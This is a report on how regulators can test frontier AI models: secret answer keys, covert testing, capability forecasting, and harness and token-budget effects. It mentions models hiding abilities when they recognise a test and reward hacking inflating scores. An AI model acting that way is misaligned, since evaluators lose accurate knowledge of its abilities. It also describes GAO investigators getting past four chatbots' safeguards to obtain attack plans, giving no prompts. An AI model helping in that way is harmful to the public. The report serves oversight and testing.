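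The method also requires both sides to know the model's architecture, which frontier developers usually keep secret. The fastest versions assume that both sides follow the agreed procedure, so a developer that broke it might corrupt the result. Like an enclave, encrypted computation cannot by itself stop a developer from supplying weaker weights than those in its commercial product.

### Publishing scrambled answers

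*Hashmarks* (2023) proposes a different approach for tests of dangerous knowledge, where the answer key could itself help an attacker. The test's author publishes each question with a hash, or scrambled version, of the correct answer. A developer runs the model on its own machines, hashes the model's answer and checks whether the two hashes match. This lets the developer keep its model in-house without the author revealing the answers.

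Nobody can calculate the answer directly from its hash, but anyone can guess an answer, hash it and compare. A multiple-choice question with four options takes at most four guesses. A six-digit answer has a million possibilities. If the author chooses a deliberately slow hashing method that takes one second per guess, one computer could try them all in about 12 days, and a thousand computers could do it in about 17 minutes.

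Long answers are harder to guess, but changing a single word changes the hash, so the method would mark a correct answer as wrong if the model phrased it differently. Hashmarks therefore work best for answers that are hard to guess and can be written in only one way, such as the name of an obscure compound in a fixed notation.

A hashmark also lets a developer check unlimited answers for free. The developer could have a model attempt a question thousands of times, keep any answer that matches, and train on it. A stronger model would find more of the answers this way. The paper itself describes hashmarks as an imperfect balance between testing for dangerous knowledge and spreading it.

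### Proving that nobody changed the test

The same kind of hash can serve as a fingerprint of the whole test, as in the exam Cruz and Aji proposed. A regulator publishes the hash before testing a model, and an auditor can later recalculate it to confirm that nobody has changed the tasks since.

This works because nobody can realistically find two files with the same hash. The widely used SHA-256 method produces a 256-bit hash, so a dishonest regulator would have to try about 2^128 files to find an easy test and a hard one that share a hash, far more than any computer could manage. A regulator that publishes a separate hash for each task can also show an auditor a few tasks while keeping the rest hidden. As with a secret pass mark, it should add a long random string to each task before hashing it.

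A file's hash does not prove that the regulator used the tasks in the file or scored them correctly. An enclave could help by signing both the score and the hash of the tasks it loaded. A regulator could also publish the hashes of 20 files and later reveal only the most convenient one, so auditors would have to ask what happened to the other 19.

Fingerprints could also show which model the regulator tested. The enclave would sign a hash of the tested weights, and inspectors could compare it with a hash of those used in the developer's commercial service. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that a version number might be enough at first, because it need not reveal anything about the model. But outsiders would have to trust the developer to label its models honestly until the developer could prove what its servers were running.

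### What evaluators do now

In the United States, CAISI relies on agreements with developers. According to CAISI, the agreements announced in May 2026 cover tests before and after a model's release and support testing in classified environments. Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* reports that experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group focused on AI and national security.

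A classified environment can protect the tasks from outsiders and from company staff without security clearance. How well it protects them from the developer depends on where the model runs and who can read the logs. CAISI did not explain either point in its announcement. The public can't look for an answer in the separate framework under Executive Order 14409 either, because the White House had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

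In March 2026, CAISI also began working with OpenMined on technical ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). An enclave like the one in the Gemini pilot would be an obvious candidate.

CAISI has little power to demand better terms. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* noted in May that the centre lacked permanent legal standing. Bucknall and colleagues argue that developers can withdraw from voluntary testing if they dislike an evaluator's conditions, so evaluators may have to accept limited access and weak assurances about privacy. But they warn that a badly written legal requirement could reverse the imbalance and put the security of companies' models at risk.

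RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, has tried to standardise access for independent evaluators. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on three workshops and the views of 39 experts. It lists six types of access, from sending a model questions to inspecting its internals or using the developer's computing infrastructure, and rates each against seven security risks, including theft of the model, stolen login details and access that continues after the evaluation ends. Developers and evaluators could then choose protections, such as permissions that expire on a set date, to fit the access a test needs.

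Hurel and colleagues propose that the field agree on common names for levels of access, adopt shared security standards and revise them as threats change. This could save each evaluator from negotiating its terms from scratch. However, the risks they list mostly concern the developer's model rather than the evaluator's tasks, and the framework does not cover tests by government regulators. Google supported the project, and staff from frontier developers attended the workshops.

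### Testing without telling the company

A government can also test a model through ordinary accounts, without telling the developer. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, did this in spring 2026 at the request of Senator Maggie Hassan. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November, describes the tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok.

GAO chose the four platforms using surveys and web traffic data, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. It randomly assigned two of them to a scenario about a mass-casualty bombing and two to one about an attack on the electrical grid. The platforms' safeguards reacted in every test, but in less than 12 hours on each platform, the investigators got past them and obtained information that could help an attacker. GAO did not disclose the prompts or which platform produced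 which results.

GAO checked the plans through research, site visits and expert interviews, though for safety reasons it did not test every instruction. It judged the plans largely viable, but they contained mistakes. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* reports that one proposed date did not match the event it was meant to coincide with, and that other answers included inaccurate maps or overlooked physical barriers.

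FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports only four tests, one for each platform. They show that a determined user could get past each company's safeguards, but they don't show how often. One success in one attempt is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true success rate as low as 5%. GAO agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials for statistical significance and that the results could not support comparisons between platforms.

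Anthropic also objected that GAO had no comparison group working without AI, so the tests could not show how much the chatbots had helped. GAO agreed that a comparison would be useful but said measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its work. OpenAI complained that the report did not consistently separate what ChatGPT contributed from what the investigators or outside sources did. These are serious limits for a regulator that wants to know how much a model adds to a danger, but they don't affect the finding that the safeguards failed.

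Google replied that GAO had tested earlier models and that Google's safeguards had continued to improve. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, said it had strengthened its protections too. According to FedScoop, it also said it treats paid American accounts, the kind GAO used, as less risky than free or foreign ones. A regulator that wanted to test a company's safeguards thoroughly would therefore need several kinds of account.

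Covert testing makes it much harder for a company to prepare for a test or substitute a safer model. Researchers exposed Volkswagen similarly, by measuring its cars' emissions on ordinary roads. Covert testing also tests protections outside the model, such as account monitoring. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing ended. Two other companies removed parts of the chat histories, and GAO could not tell whether these were safety measures or errors, according to IBTimes UK.

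A covert tester can only use models the company has already released, with their safeguards in place, so covert tests cannot replace access to a version without safeguards. They can, however, check whether the safeguards a regulator examined before release still work in the product people use.

A covert test also stops being secret once the company learns which conversations belonged to it. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* reports that Anthropic asked GAO for more detail so that it could reproduce the results and perhaps strengthen its safeguards. OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and replayed the requests behind them on its newer model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said Astra generally refused more often and gave safer answers, but GAO did not independently verify this. GAO would need to write new prompts to test the claim fairly.

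## How well do results on one generation of models predict the next?

A regulator preparing to test the next model may want to predict its average score on a test, whether it will have an ability that no earlier model had, or when some model will cross a danger threshold. Average scores are the easiest to forecast, at least a few months ahead. Dates are harder because a small error in the estimated rate of progress can move the predicted date by a year or more.

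New abilities are the hardest to predict. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work by David Owen, who could predict models' combined score on a large collection of tasks but not their performance on individual tasks. A danger threshold often depends on a few individual tasks, such as completing one simulated attack.

### Extrapolating an S-shaped curve

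The usual method relates a model's score to its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations its developer used to train it. A score can't fall below 0 or rise above 1, so researchers fit an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid:

y = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ax + b)))

Here y is the score, x is the logarithm of the compute, a sets how steep the curve is, and b sets where the steep part lies. The researcher finds the a and b that best fit the scores of existing models, estimates x for a future model, and reads the expected score off the curve.

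This works poorly when all the existing scores are close to zero. The formula can be rearranged as a straight line, ln(y/(1 − y)) = ax + b, whose slope then depends on a handful of successes. Suppose one model solves 1 task out of 100, and a second model with ten times the compute solves 2. The line through these results reaches 50% at about 340,000 times the second model's compute. If the second model had solved 4 tasks, the line would reach 50% at about 175 times its compute. A model with a true success rate of 2% solves at least 4 tasks out of 100 about 14% of the time, so luck alone could produce a difference this large.

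The curve may also level off below 100%, for instance because some tasks are faulty. If it levels off at L, scores near zero roughly follow L × e^(ax + b). Doubling L and reducing b by ln 2 leaves those scores almost unchanged, so we can't tell from them whether the curve levels off at 40% or 80%.

Scores in the middle of the curve are much more informative than scores near the bottom. With 100 tasks, the standard error of ln(y/(1 − y)) is about 0.7 when the score is 2% and 0.2 when it is 50%. The tasks that most alarm a regulator are usually ones that almost no model can do yet, so their future scores are the hardest to predict. Partial credit and easier versions of these tasks help because they produce scores further up the curve.

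### From compute to general ability

Most frontier developers no longer publish how much compute they use, and they keep finding ways to get more out of the same amount. In 2024 Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto proposed observational scaling laws, which use the scores of existing models instead of new training experiments. They looked for the weighted combination of benchmark scores that best captured the differences between many models. Pimpale and colleagues report that this single number accounted for about 80% of the variation. It can therefore serve as a measure of general ability, and a sigmoid can turn it into a prediction for another benchmark. But the method can't make predictions for a new family of models until someone has tested some of them on several benchmarks.

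Pimpale and colleagues added a step to forecast the scores of models that don't exist yet. They first fitted a straight line to the general ability of the best models over time, then used a sigmoid to convert that ability into a benchmark score. They tried both the weighted combination and Chatbot Arena ratings as measures of ability. Release date serves as a proxy for both growing compute and better training methods.

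To test the method, they sorted 38 models by date into four groups. They fitted the curves to the oldest group and predicted the next group's scores, then added that group to the data and repeated. For the best models in each group, the typical error across six benchmarks was 8.2 percentage points with the weighted combination and 9.5 with Arena ratings. Predicting scores directly from dates gave an error of 12.5 points. Some of the groups covered only two months, so forecasts made a year ahead may have much larger errors.

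### Does the curve hold for later models?

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with about 5,000 existing models and more than 2,000 that they evaluated themselves. For each amount of compute, they estimated the score that 98% of models stay below, which they call the capability boundary. This boundary is more useful to a regulator than an average, because a dangerous model is likely to be one of the best for its compute. They fitted the boundary to models from one period and counted how many models from the next period exceeded it, which would be about 2% if the boundary still held.

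On four of six benchmarks, the share of models below the boundary was within 2 percentage points of the target. Even a 2-point shortfall is substantial, because it would mean that twice as many models as expected had scored above the boundary. The measure also doesn't reflect how far above the boundary those models scored. The error averaged 2.2 points across all six benchmarks, compared with 3.6 points for a boundary that did not account for compute.

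The boundary failed most clearly on hard competition maths, where later models beat it too often. In a separate analysis based on model size, Zhang and colleagues estimated the best score a 13-billion-parameter model could reach. Between the start and end of their data, it rose from 3% to 94% on the maths problems and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, which mostly tests knowledge. A forecast based only on model size would have missed both gains. Long cyberattacks also require many steps of reasoning, so they probably resemble the maths problems more than the knowledge questions, and a regulator shouldn't rely on the boundary staying stable for them.

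To avoid extrapolating, Zhang and colleagues compared the periods only over the range of compute that both covered. Their result therefore applies to new models within that range, but regulators worry most about models trained with more compute than any before. They also tested 2,400 further open models from April 2024 to March 2026. On most benchmarks, the best of these stayed below the old boundary. The main exceptions were again in maths.

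Zhang and colleagues also recovered almost the same boundary with about 20% of the testing budget by choosing models spread across the range of compute. A regulator that has to rerun older models after changing its suite could save money the same way.

Contamination could make a forecast wrong by inflating the scores it is based on. Zhang and colleagues checked for this by comparing models' scores on AIME 2025, a maths contest from February 2025, with their scores on an older test, MATH-500. If scores on both tests follow sigmoids in compute, plotting ln(y/(1 − y)) for one test against the other, where y is a model's score, should give a straight line. Models released after the contest could have trained on its questions, so if those models alone were shifted above the line on AIME 2025, that would suggest inflation.

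Among 90 models with overlapping MATH-500 scores, the later ones did slightly better on AIME 2025 than the line predicted. A shift that large would occur by chance about 15% of the time, so this is not clear evidence of contamination, though Zhang and colleagues could not rule out a modest effect. The check would also miss training that raised both scores together, such as practice on many similar problems.

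### How the forecasts turned out

In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues used release dates and Arena ratings to forecast scores for January 2026 on three tests of AI agents. SWE-bench Verified tests software repair, Cybench uses tasks from professional hacking competitions, and RE-Bench uses machine-learning research problems on which a score of 1 matches human experts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the actual scores at the end of 2025, along with the median forecasts of 421 people surveyed about a year earlier.

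| Benchmark | Curve forecast for January 2026 | Median survey forecast for end of 2025 | Best score by end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The curve forecast for RE-Bench was probably too low because it relied on results from METR, which had put little effort into elicitation. Elicitation can matter as much as a new generation of models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified with Pimpale and colleagues' simple harness and 62.2% with the best public one. The final RE-Bench score of 1.13 is also less certain because it covers only five of the seven problems.

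Both forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high. Pimpale and colleagues had assumed that scores could reach 100%, but a model that failed all the faulty tasks found in OpenAI's audit could score only about 84%. Epoch AI doubted that faulty tasks explained the shortfall, because different models had together solved 87% of the tasks. However, a model that has memorized the original fix can pass even a faulty task, so some of the tasks in that 87% may be faulty.

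The Cybench error is the most worrying for a regulator because both forecasts underestimated a potentially dangerous ability by 16 to 20 points. Epoch AI read the reasons some survey respondents gave and found that some had not extrapolated the existing trend. Many expected companies to avoid reporting high scores on a hacking test, which was a guess about what companies would publish rather than what models could do.

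The forecast dates were very uncertain. Pimpale and colleagues expected models to match human experts on RE-Bench around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. A model did so by the end of 2025, so a regulator that had planned for December 2026 would have been about a year late. Planning for the early end of the interval would have avoided this.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings during 2025, which is closer to predicting a new ability. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high, and it did. Many had doubted that models could give novices meaningful help with such weapons. Respondents did better on cybersecurity and autonomy. They gave 60% and 65% chances that those ratings would rise from low to medium, and both did. One event can't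 prove a 30% forecast wrong, and the ratings also depend on OpenAI's judgement.

### Do experts do better than curves?

In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records) about LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best score to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

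The institute cautions that the benchmark's problems change, so later scores may be lower. A reader commented under the post that the score came from a subset of 15 problems, and that GPT-5.2 solved five of them. If so, its true success rate could be between about 15% and 58%. The experts still look too pessimistic, but the result doesn't show that progress was five years ahead of their forecast.

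The experts had underestimated AI before. In an earlier tournament, they gave probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% to the scores that models later achieved on three benchmarks, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Superforecasters gave the same scores probabilities of only 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that most, including his own, had underestimated progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it the most. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

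Some forecasts from outside the companies also predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes a rapid path to superintelligence. Two of its creators, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to about 75%. A regulator therefore can't correct expert forecasts simply by assuming that progress will always be faster than predicted.

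### Doubling times

AISI and METR measure how quickly models' time horizons grow and use the trend to forecast when models will be able to complete longer tasks. AISI estimates how long each task in its narrow cyber suite would take a human expert, then calculates a model's time horizon, which is the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

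In November 2025 AISI estimated that the best models' cyber time horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours takes almost five doublings, or about 39 months at the slower rate and 23 months at the faster one, so the revision alone would move the predicted date of an eight-hour model 16 months earlier.

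AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. AISI couldn't tell how far ahead of the trend Mythos Preview was, because it solved the suite's longest tasks, which take an expert up to 12 hours. AISI also didn't know whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. Its forecast for the hardened range Zero Energy later turned out to be wrong too.

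Before these models arrived, the estimate of 4.7 months had looked stable. AISI had recalculated it with each model left out in turn, and it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This check shows that the estimate didn't depend on any single model in the data, but it can't show whether the next model will follow the trend.

The jump seems to extend beyond AISI's tasks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combines about 15 cyber benchmarks into one index, on which Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend. Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model can write attacks that exploit weaknesses, so the index is a poorer measure of how well it can find them.

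METR's estimates for software tasks have changed too. Its figures imply a doubling time of about seven months if the trend starts in 2019, but its January 2026 update gave 89 days for the period since 2024. AISI used METR's data to calculate a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024, or 4 months with Mythos Preview included. METR's figures are based on a 50% success rate and AISI's on 80%. A regulator that bases a plan on a doubling time therefore needs to know which success rate, starting date and models were used to calculate it.

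Changes to the test can also move a forecast. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, three months after the previous forecast. An AI company reaches this milestone when it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The reasons for the change included a new version of METR's time horizon measure and results from new models.

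People forecasting the same measure still disagree by years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked when a model would complete METR's eight-hour tasks 80% of the time. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

### Will a warning come first?

Regulators who test for dangerous abilities usually assume that some model will show a weaker form of an ability before any model has the dangerous form, which gives them warning and time to prepare. This assumption held on AISI's range The Last Ones, where Claude Opus 4.6 got halfway through the attack on average before Mythos Preview completed it.

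The way a test is scored can hide early signs of improvement. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and a model has the same independent chance of succeeding at each one. At 90% per step, it completes the whole attack about 3% of the time. At 95%, it completes the attack about 19% of the time, and at 98%, about 52%. A tester who recorded only completed attacks would see a sudden jump, even though the model had improved steadily at the individual steps. Pimpale and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues showing that an abrupt rise on one measure can be smooth on another.

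Better scoring does not help if no one tests a model at the intermediate stage. If a company releases few models, each much stronger than the last, one may be harmless and the next dangerous. Bova, Di Stefano and Han note that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, has also produced large and sudden gains in narrow fields. Even at the intermediate stage, testers could miss the warning if a model hides an ability when it recognises a test.

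Support for the assumption is therefore mixed. Average scores usually improve gradually, but that doesn't prove every dangerous ability will. The assumption is safest for abilities made up of many smaller skills that testers can measure separately.

### A mathematical model of missed danger

In *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) studied imperfect testing when the warning-sign assumption holds. They place all dangers on a single scale and order tests by the level of danger they can detect. A model can fail a test it is capable of passing, but it never passes a test above its level. Testers estimate the model's level as the highest level at which a test detects danger, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

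The quality of the tests at each level u is a detection rate, r(u). The probability that the testers' estimate is no higher than some level v is the probability that every test between v and Y misses:

P(estimate ≤ v) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from v to Y

If the detection rate is a constant k, this becomes e^(−k(Y − v)). When Y is well above zero, the estimate is on average 1/k below the true level, so doubling the tests' sensitivity halves the average error.

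The paper illustrates this with a scale from 0 to 10 and a danger threshold at 5. Detection rates of 2 and 0.5 reproduce the results it reports. If danger rises by one level per period, the better tests detect the crossing after an average of 0.5 periods and the weaker ones after 1.5. Even the weaker tests have only about an 8% chance of missing the crossing by the time the models reach level 10, because they cover every level above the threshold and so provide many chances to detect it.

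The outcome is much worse if testers stop developing new tests as models improve. When Bova and colleagues let the detection rate fall to 0.1 above level 6, the chance of never detecting the crossing rises to about 9% with the better tests and 41% with the weaker ones. With the better tests, the estimate of danger is about 0.5 too low when the true level is 6, and the same formula gives an average shortfall of about 3.6 at level 10. Danger would therefore appear to a regulator to level off around 6.4 while it was still rising.

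A budget cut can have the same effect after a delay. In one of the paper's simulations, testers invest heavily at first and then cut back under competitive pressure. The early tests cover levels that models have not yet reached, so the estimates become more accurate for a while, then suddenly get worse once models pass the last well-tested level. A regulator that looked only at its recent accuracy would have no reason to expect the failure.

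Testing only for the most severe dangers also delays detection. If the weak tests cover levels up to 6 and the strong ones start there, testers still detect a crossing, but about one period later than with consistent testing and with almost no trend visible beforehand. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing a fixed budget between tests near the current frontier, which show how fast models are approaching the threshold, and tests for more severe dangers, which limit how long a crossing can go unnoticed.

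These numbers are illustrative, not measured. Bova and colleagues say that detection rates are hard to work out from real evaluations and that some of their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. Their single scale can't represent an AI system that is excellent at hacking but poor at biology. Their model also leaves out false alarms, although reward hacking can make a real system look more capable than it is. Whatever the exact figures, if tests cover the upper levels poorly, a low estimate may reflect missing tests rather than a safe system.

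### Setting a safety margin

Because forecasts can be wrong, a regulator has to decide how wide a safety margin to leave between its alarm and the danger threshold. It also needs a rule for retesting often enough that a model can't cross the whole margin between tests. One rule is to retest after a fixed increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better training methods as extra compute.

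Developers included such rules in their early safety policies. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, called for new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute. OpenAI's first framework used a twofold increase, and Google DeepMind's, from 2024, aimed to test after every sixfold increase. All three companies have since rewritten their policies, so these numbers may no longer apply. Bova and colleagues noted in 2024 that such policies were voluntary and set no explicit penalty for companies that broke them.

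The same multiple of compute can add different amounts of danger. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute adds 1.4 to ln(y/(1 − y)), roughly the steeper slope in the earlier example. A fourfold increase would then raise a score of 5% to about 11%, but a score of 30% to about 50%. With a slope of 3, it would raise the 5% score to about 24%. A regulator would need to know the slope to choose the margin, but the slope is very hard to estimate from low scores.

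A model can also improve without a large new training run. Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower, then solved it a month later when AISI tested a newer checkpoint (a saved version of the same model). AISI concluded that notable jumps in capability don't always require a new release. A rule based on compute could miss such a jump unless the developer's measure of effective compute included the later training. A regulator should therefore also retest at fixed intervals and whenever a developer substantially changes a model or its harness.

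A regulator that retests models regularly can use the doubling time to calculate a safety margin. If time horizons double every 4.7 months, they grow by about 56% between tests three months apart. A model that arrives seven months ahead of the trend, as Mythos Preview did on Epoch AI's cyber index, would have a horizon 2.8 times as long as expected. To allow for both, the regulator would have to act when a model's horizon reaches about 1/4.4 of the dangerous length, or about 1 hour 50 minutes if the dangerous length is eight hours.

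The seven-month allowance comes from a single jump on a different measure, and a larger jump is possible. A wide margin would also require a developer to add safeguards or restrict access while its model was still two doublings below the threshold, about ten months early at that rate if no jump occurs.

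## Does a test measure the same thing when the model is more capable?

A score of 60% should mean the same thing for this year's model as for last year's. Otherwise a regulator can't tell from the models' scores how much more dangerous the newer one is. Psychologists call this measurement invariance. For AI models, it means two models of equal ability have an equal chance of solving each task, regardless of generation.

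Researchers who study human tests check each question to see whether it measures the same thing in different groups. If people with the same ability but from different groups, such as men and women, perform differently on a question, the researchers suspect that it measures something besides that ability. Such a difference is called differential item functioning, and *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) proposes looking for it in AI benchmarks.

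A common check is the Mantel–Haenszel method, which matches test-takers by total score and then compares the groups on a single question. Suppose 50 older models and 50 newer ones each solve about 60% of a suite, but 30 of the older models and 45 of the newer ones solve a particular task. The odds of success on that task are 30 to 20, or 1.5, for the older models and 45 to 5, or 9, for the newer ones. The newer models have six times the odds despite the same overall score, so the tester would look for a cause, such as a leaked answer.

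*What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) applies the method to MMLU, comparing model families instead of groups of people. But a 2025 review, *Large Language Model Psychometrics*, described such checks across model families as "still nascent". A regulator would find them hard to run because there are few frontier models and the newer ones usually score higher, which leaves few pairs with similar scores to compare. The method also misses any change that affects all tasks equally, because it would also shift the total scores used for matching.

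There are good reasons to doubt that a test measures the same thing in every AI model. *Position* (2025), which argues against giving AI models tests designed for humans, points out that developers fine-tune their models on different data. Training a model on legal questions may raise its MMLU score, but that would not show that its general intelligence had risen. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite. If a single ability decided every result, a stronger model would do at least as well on every task, apart from luck.

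### When a stronger model takes another route

A proxy task can be a sound test for one model and a poor test for a stronger one. According to *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), a regulator can use a proxy as evidence of safety only if a model that fails it must also be unable to do the dangerous task. The skill that the proxy tests must therefore be necessary for the harm. If a model could cause the harm another way, failing the proxy is weak evidence of safety.

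Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a model can take over a company's network, and tests whether it can write software that exploits a security flaw. An older model fails the test and has no other way into the network, so the result is reassuring. A newer model also fails, but it can write messages convincing enough to make an employee hand over a password. The newer model is unsafe even though it gets the same score as the older one.

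Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think testers can sometimes justify a proxy for misuse by people. The testers would need to understand the possible routes to harm as well as the attacker does, which takes a lot of specialist knowledge, especially if the attacker is a government. Barnett and Thiergart see no way yet to justify a proxy for harm that an AI system causes on its own, because the system might use a method no human would think of.

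Forecasts about later models also depend on a weaker skill appearing before the dangerous one, as a warning. Barnett and Thiergart accept that some skills probably appear in a fixed order. For example, a model will likely manage basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. But they know of no rigorous way to establish such an order in general.

They propose that developers publish the assumptions behind their tests and justify them to outside experts, and that development stop if the tests show unacceptable danger or the justifications are inadequate. They also say that many of the assumptions can't be justified today, so the rule is very strict. Applied literally, it could halt a developer whose model had passed every available test. A regulator could drop the automatic halt but still require developers to state their assumptions, and it would then at least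 know which routes nobody had tested.

A cyber range reduces the problem because the model can choose its own way through the network. But if testers give credit for each step of an expected attack, a model that finds a shortcut could score lower than one that takes every expected step. Testers should also record whether the model reached the final goal, and how.

### The harness can hold back a newer model

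The same model can get very different scores on the same tasks, depending on the harness. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number that people needed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on the same semi-private games.

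The harnesses differ in what the model can remember. The Standard harness, which treats every company's models alike, lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses features OpenAI designed for its own models to keep the model's hidden reasoning between actions and summarise the history when it gets too long. The choice of harness affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter, 34 points more than its best score on the Standard harness.

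OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the model scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% when it could keep its reasoning and summarise its history. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support OpenAI's explanation.

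Comparing results from different harnesses can greatly exaggerate progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% on the semi-private games with Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored about 55 points higher than Sol, not 92. The gain with each model's best set-up is unknown, because these sources give no semi-private score for Sol on the Provider Adapter.

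Keeping the harness fixed doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. Developers train newer models to work with particular memory features, so an old harness that lacks them may hold back a new model more than an old one. OpenAI recommends a shared set-up for comparing models and the strongest credible set-up for finding out what a model can do. In OpenAI's cyber ranges, GPT-5.5 did better when the harness summarised long histories. A regulator that wants both a trend and an estimate of danger has to test each new model in both set-ups, since an attacker can choose the better harness.

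### A fixed budget cuts off the hardest tasks

A limit on tokens also affects some models more than others. AISI found that the number of tokens a model needs for a task grows with the time a skilled person would need. A fixed limit therefore stops the longest tasks first, which mainly the newest models could finish. No model AISI tested completed The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack, with a limit below 30 million tokens. Models solved about 8% of the tasks in AISI's narrow cyber suite only with at least 10 million tokens.

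AISI reports that each doubling of the budget raises the success rate on the narrow tasks by about the same number of points. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found the same pattern on longer attacks, with no sign of levelling off. This makes thorough testing expensive. If each doubling adds 3 points, gaining another 12 points takes 16 times the budget per attempt.

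In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on other subjects. They gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic much larger budgets than usual and let them submit up to 999 answers per attempt. The table compares scores at the largest commonly used budget with scores at the researchers' own limit.

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual limit (tokens) | New limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
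|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced maths | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Work at a command line | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software repair | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical advice | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software tests were small mostly because their token limits were already generous. AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on these tests by about 25%. On HealthBench, by contrast, using 600 times as many tokens barely changed the score. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an attack. The FrontierMath figure is rough because it is based on 12 problems and the gain varied widely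 between models.

The generous rules also make the models look somewhat better than they are. An attempt counted as a success if any of its answers was correct, and in half of the attempts the software told the model whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. An ordinary user with a hard question has nobody to confirm the answer, but an attacker can see whether a break-in worked, so the high-budget scores are most realistic for cyber tests.

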